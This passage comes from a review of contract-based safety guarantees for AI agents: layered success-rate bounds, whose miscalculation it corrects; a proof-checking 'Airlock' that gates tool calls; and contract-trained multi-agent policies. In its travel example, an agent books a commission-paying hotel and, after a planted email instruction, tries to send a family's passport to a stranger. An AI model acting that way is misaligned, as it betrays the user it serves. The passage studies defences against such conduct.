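The paper's numerical example shows how easily such figures go wrong. It assumes success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers, so the Fréchet bound guarantees that all three succeed in at least 77% of runs. The paper then adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, 2% per pair, and presents the resulting 83% as a tighter lower bound. But 83% is an upper bound, because the formula counts as safe the runs in which all three layers fail. The exact value for these figures is 82.6%.

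The chain rule is also exact, so it should give 82.6% too, but the paper gets 85.7%. This is because the paper sets the operational layer's success rate, given that the user layer has succeeded, at 94%, while its other figures imply 91.6%. All these numbers are illustrative, but a safety case built on the supposed lower bound would still overstate the success rate.

The architecture covers a single agent. Bensalem and colleagues note that messages from other agents would need another layer to trace each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

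### Guarantees in the tools

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes the guarantee independent of the model's behaviour, so that behaviour doesn't have to be estimated. The agent can act only through a program called the Airlock, and with every tool call it has to submit a formal proof that the call respects an agreed contract. The Airlock works out the statement that needs proving, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, and the agent, rather than the trusted program, has to find it.

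In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. Later, an email with a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send the passport to a stranger's address. The Airlock rejects this call too, without recognising it as an attack.

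To state what the agent has to prove, let s be a record of everything the contract concerns, such as spending and bookings, and let C(s) mean that s satisfies the contract. Each tool comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting from s, might pass through s′. For every s that satisfies C and matches what the agent can see, the proof must establish that

D(i, s, s′) is true for at least one s′, and C(s′) is true for every such s′.

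The second condition covers everything the tool might do, including charging a fee or failing halfway. The first prevents vacuous satisfaction. For example, the model of the payment-claim tool excludes claims made before the trip is fully arranged, so without the first condition, such a claim would pass because there would be no s′ to check.

A proof about records and models protects the family only if both match reality. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore need several further conditions:

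- **Coverage:** D includes every state that the real tool can pass through. D is therefore an over-approximation, like the sets that verifiers compute for neural networks.
- **Fidelity:** the record stays a true description of the world while the tools run. The payment tool ensures this by registering each payment before sending it, so that no charge can arrive from a payment missing from the record.
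- **Adequacy:** whenever the record is true and satisfies C, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended.
- **Isolation:** the agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

They prove that under these conditions, if the proof checker is correct and the Airlock runs correctly, the world stays safe from the start of the contract until it closes, for every agent, including a malicious one. In assume-guarantee terms, the tools and the Airlock assume nothing about which requests the agent makes, so neither a planted instruction nor an update by the provider can invalidate the proof.

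### From local to global guarantees

Proving coverage and fidelity again for each new contract would be a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues group tools into reusable modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. Each module also describes what can change while none of its tools is running. For example, the payment module has to allow for a merchant charging for an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel.

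Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if the modules are compatible and coverage and fidelity hold within each one, both properties also hold for the combined tools. Modules are compatible when a running tool changes the other modules only in ways that their idle descriptions allow. For a booking call, for example, the proof splits any change into its effect on bookings and its effect on payments. Compatibility ensures that each module's description already covers its part of the change, so the local proofs apply to both. Ciliberto and colleagues relate this condition to Cliff Jones's rely and guarantee conditions.

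Adequacy doesn't carry over from the modules to the system in this way. Two payment modules could each stay within a limit of €2,000 and together spend €4,000. To prevent this, the contract has to limit the sum of the two records. Similarly, only a constraint that covers both the customer records and the outgoing email can rule out the leak in Spera's example. The theorem lets developers reuse the proofs about the tools, but someone still has to write and check the constraint for the whole system. The paper considers one agent under one contract and leaves several agents with shared resources to a second paper.

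The contract can also be wrong. It might require a flight and a hotel but forget to require that their dates match. Some of its terms still depend on a learned component, because a language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels. The proof guarantees that the recorded rating is at least 7, but a hotel might get that rating with a cleverly worded description. If the agent's model runs on another company's computers, that company also receives everything the agent reads, even if the Airlock checks every tool call.

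Ciliberto and colleagues formalised their theorems in the proof checker Lean. They don't report how often agents find the required proofs in time or how many useful tasks the agents complete, which matters because an agent that never finds a proof is safe but does nothing.

### Policies trained to meet contracts

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, use contracts to decide what each agent should learn. Their agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The method divides a team task into steps, and each step has a contract with a time limit t and a required success probability p. A policy satisfies the contract if, from every state in which the step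 might begin,

P(the step succeeds within time t) ≥ p.

Policies can be replaced because each contract must hold from every starting state, and a step's starting states include every state in which the previous step could successfully end. A new policy for the previous step may therefore succeed in a different end state without making the next contract false. A new policy doesn't qualify as a replacement if its success rate is below p from any starting state, even if its average is higher than the old policy's.

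Klukas and Neary prove that if each policy satisfies its contract, the combined policies satisfy the combined contract. The proof is almost immediate because only one step is in progress at a time, and agents not involved in it wait without interfering. This restriction avoids the circular assumptions that arise when components act on each other at the same time, but it excludes many real teams.

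The first test of the method used a maze where a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess and press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Moves sometimes go wrong and can land an agent in lava. During training, the program measures how often each policy succeeds, calculates what the team needs from each step, and trains the policies that fall furthest short. It can also give a step to a different agent or choose another route.

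After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded at the first plate in 1% of attempts and at the final step to the throne in 55%. The program switched to another route and assigned two of that route's plates to the knight. After 2.75 million steps, the estimated success rates for the six steps of the new route were between 98% and 100%. Multiplying these rates gives about 96% for the whole route.

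The researchers also compared the method with three others on three cooperative tasks in simulated grids. The contract-trained teams had a 100% success rate in the final evaluation of all five training runs for each task, while the other methods' reliability varied by task. In a small timing test, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. The contract-trained teams sometimes took more moves to finish, which is consistent with their taking turns.

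These experiments are good evidence that contracts can divide up training efficiently, but weaker evidence that finished policies can replace each other. Agents exchanged roles during training, and the program reused some policies for similar steps after training them further, but the researchers did not swap one finished policy for another and retest the team. The policies were lookup tables for small grids, not neural networks. The success rates came from sampled attempts, so they don't prove that p holds from the worst starting state.

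### Where trust rests

All three approaches write contracts for agents, but they ask people to trust different things.

| Approach | What people have to trust | What a new model or policy invalidates |
|---|---|---|
| Bensalem and colleagues | Measured success rates of the model and the checks around it | All the measured rates |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | The tools, their models, the Airlock and the wording of the contract | None of the safety proofs, though the new model may find fewer proofs |
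| Klukas and Neary | The training and testing of each policy | The evidence for that policy's own contract |

Trusting the tools gives the strongest guarantee when harm requires a tool call, such as making a payment or disclosing a passport. Tools change less often than models, and their behaviour is easier to describe. A company could therefore put its strictest limits in the tools and use measured checks for the rest.

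But some harm comes from the text an agent writes. An agent can give a patient wrong medical advice even when the tool that delivers the message works perfectly. To rule this out, a contract would have to formalise "the advice is correct", which is as hard as formalising "the image shows a pedestrian". Another model could judge the advice, but trust in the contract would then depend on that model and its measured error rate.

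Training to a contract doesn't solve this problem either. In a maze, a program can start a policy from any square and recognise success when the king reaches the throne. But nobody can list all the states in which a conversation with a patient might begin, and someone would again have to judge the advice to recognise success.
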